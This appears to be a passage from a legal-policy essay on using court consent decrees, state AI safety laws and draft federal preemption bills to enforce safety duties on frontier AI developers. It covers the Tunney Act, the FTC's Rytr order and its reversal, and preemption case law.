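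Federal antitrust law has a better procedure for approving decrees. Under the Tunney Act, the Justice Department must publish a proposed decree and normally allow 60 days for comments before the judge decides whether it is in the public interest. The Microsoft decree drew more than 30,000 comments. A state attorney general could promise the same procedure for an AI decree, so that rivals and independent researchers could point out weak tests before they became binding. The developer could agree to follow the main safety duties during the comment period so that the public isn't left unprotected.

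Publishing the draft would not help people judge the results. Tech Policy Press quoted a concern that the states will have to keep Meta's audit reports confidential, so parents won't see the underlying data. Arturo Béjar, a Meta whistleblower, argued in the same article for "effectiveness obligations", with the harm to young people measured independently. An AI decree would need a similar requirement, such as independent measurement of how often a model's safeguards fail.

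### When a later government loses interest

Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool let users produce large numbers of false reviews, and the company accepted an order not to sell any service dedicated to writing reviews. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside. It said the original complaint did not meet the law's requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The decision followed President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required the agency to review earlier orders of this kind.

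The FTC's original case against Rytr was open to criticism because people could use the tool honestly. But the speed of the reversal is worrying for anyone relying on settlements. The FTC had issued the order itself, so it could undo it without persuading a judge. A court decree would be more durable, but a new attorney general could leave it in place and never ask the court to enforce it when the monitor reported a breach.

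Michael McConnell argued in *Why Hold Elections?* (1987) that officials could use consent decrees to keep their policies in force after voters replaced them. That danger is greatest when the government is the defendant and a decree commits later administrations to spending money or running a programme in a certain way. When the government is the plaintiff, as it would be against an AI developer, later administrations instead have too much freedom not to enforce the decree.

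Having several states as plaintiffs would help protect a decree from changes in office. The California Attorney General described the Meta coalition as bipartisan and counted 51 attorneys general in it, and no single election could replace them all. An AI decree should let any plaintiff state ask the judge to enforce it without the others' permission. A small coalition from a single party would offer much less protection.

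### The laws and pledges of 2026

Decrees would now have to fit around a growing set of state laws. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois followed with a law modelled on the other two. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as part of a push for states to build a national framework in the absence of federal rules. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the law goes further than SB 53 by requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices.

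Two draft federal bills would considerably change the legal position. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which a safety group criticised as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. Senate negotiators want to go further, with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Both drafts would override some state AI laws.

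The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, it published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball calls the arrangement self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main safety terms |
|---|---|---|
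| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
| House draft | Not law | Address and disclose catastrophic risks |
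| Senate draft | Not law | A duty of care, and a government power to block models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor |

The accord gained deadlines in December. By the end of the month, each company is supposed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models, a state could still sue for deception and ask for a monitor in the settlement.

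### Whether Congress could override a decree

Preemption is the rule that a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. It would not affect a decree that the FTC obtained under federal law, but it could affect one based on state law. Whether it did would depend on the federal statute's wording and on whether the judge had already entered the decree.

The House draft would stop states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably bar new lawsuits under SB 53. A nuisance or consumer-protection claim would have a better chance of surviving, because those laws apply to every kind of business. But the developer would argue that the state was using a general law to regulate model training, and that argument could succeed if the statute were worded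 more broadly.

An existing decree raises a harder question, because the developer agreed to it. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), passengers sued over changes to a frequent-flyer programme. A federal statute barred states from enforcing any law relating to airlines' rates, routes or services. The Supreme Court held that the statute blocked the passengers' claims under Illinois consumer law but not their claim for breach of contract, because the airline had chosen to make the promises in the contract. A state could argue that a developer likewise chose the duties in its decree.

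The comparison with an airline is imperfect because an airline writes its programme to attract customers, while a developer signs a decree because a state has sued it. A judge might therefore see the decree as a form of state regulation. *System Federation v. Wright* (1961) would also help the developer. In that case, a railway and its unions had agreed to a decree that forbade discrimination against non-union workers. Congress later allowed agreements that required workers to join a union, and the Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have modified the decree to reflect the new law.

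A three-year ban on state enforcement would not make safety testing unlawful or contradict the purpose of the tests, so the state would have a reasonable argument for keeping the decree, but it couldn't count on winning. It could improve its chances by basing the complaint on general laws as well as SB 53 and having the developer state in the decree that it accepts the duties voluntarily. Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating whether existing judgments survive.

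### What decrees could still add

The state laws give developers a good deal of control over their own frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. According to Not For Private Gain, it is weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The newer framework applies mainly to models OpenAI deploys externally and lacks the older one's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical capability. OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for breaking the newer framework, so its legally enforceable promises may now be weaker than its voluntary ones.

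A decree could make the stronger promises binding on a developer that has already had a serious failure, and give a monitor access that the company couldn't withdraw. Illinois's yearly audits would make a decree less necessary for routine checks, though a developer could release several models between audits. The Senate draft would reduce the need further if it became law, because a federal agency could then block a release without waiting for a lawsuit.

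Even with a frontier-safety statute in place, the government would probably still use decrees to settle cases. Congress had passed the statutes behind the Microsoft and housing decrees long before either case began. Those statutes prohibited the conduct and gave the government a credible threat at trial, and the decrees supplied the technical detail. A frontier-safety statute would put an attorney general in the same position, with much more leverage in negotiations than a claim over a misleading advertisement or the threat of a $1 million fine would provide.
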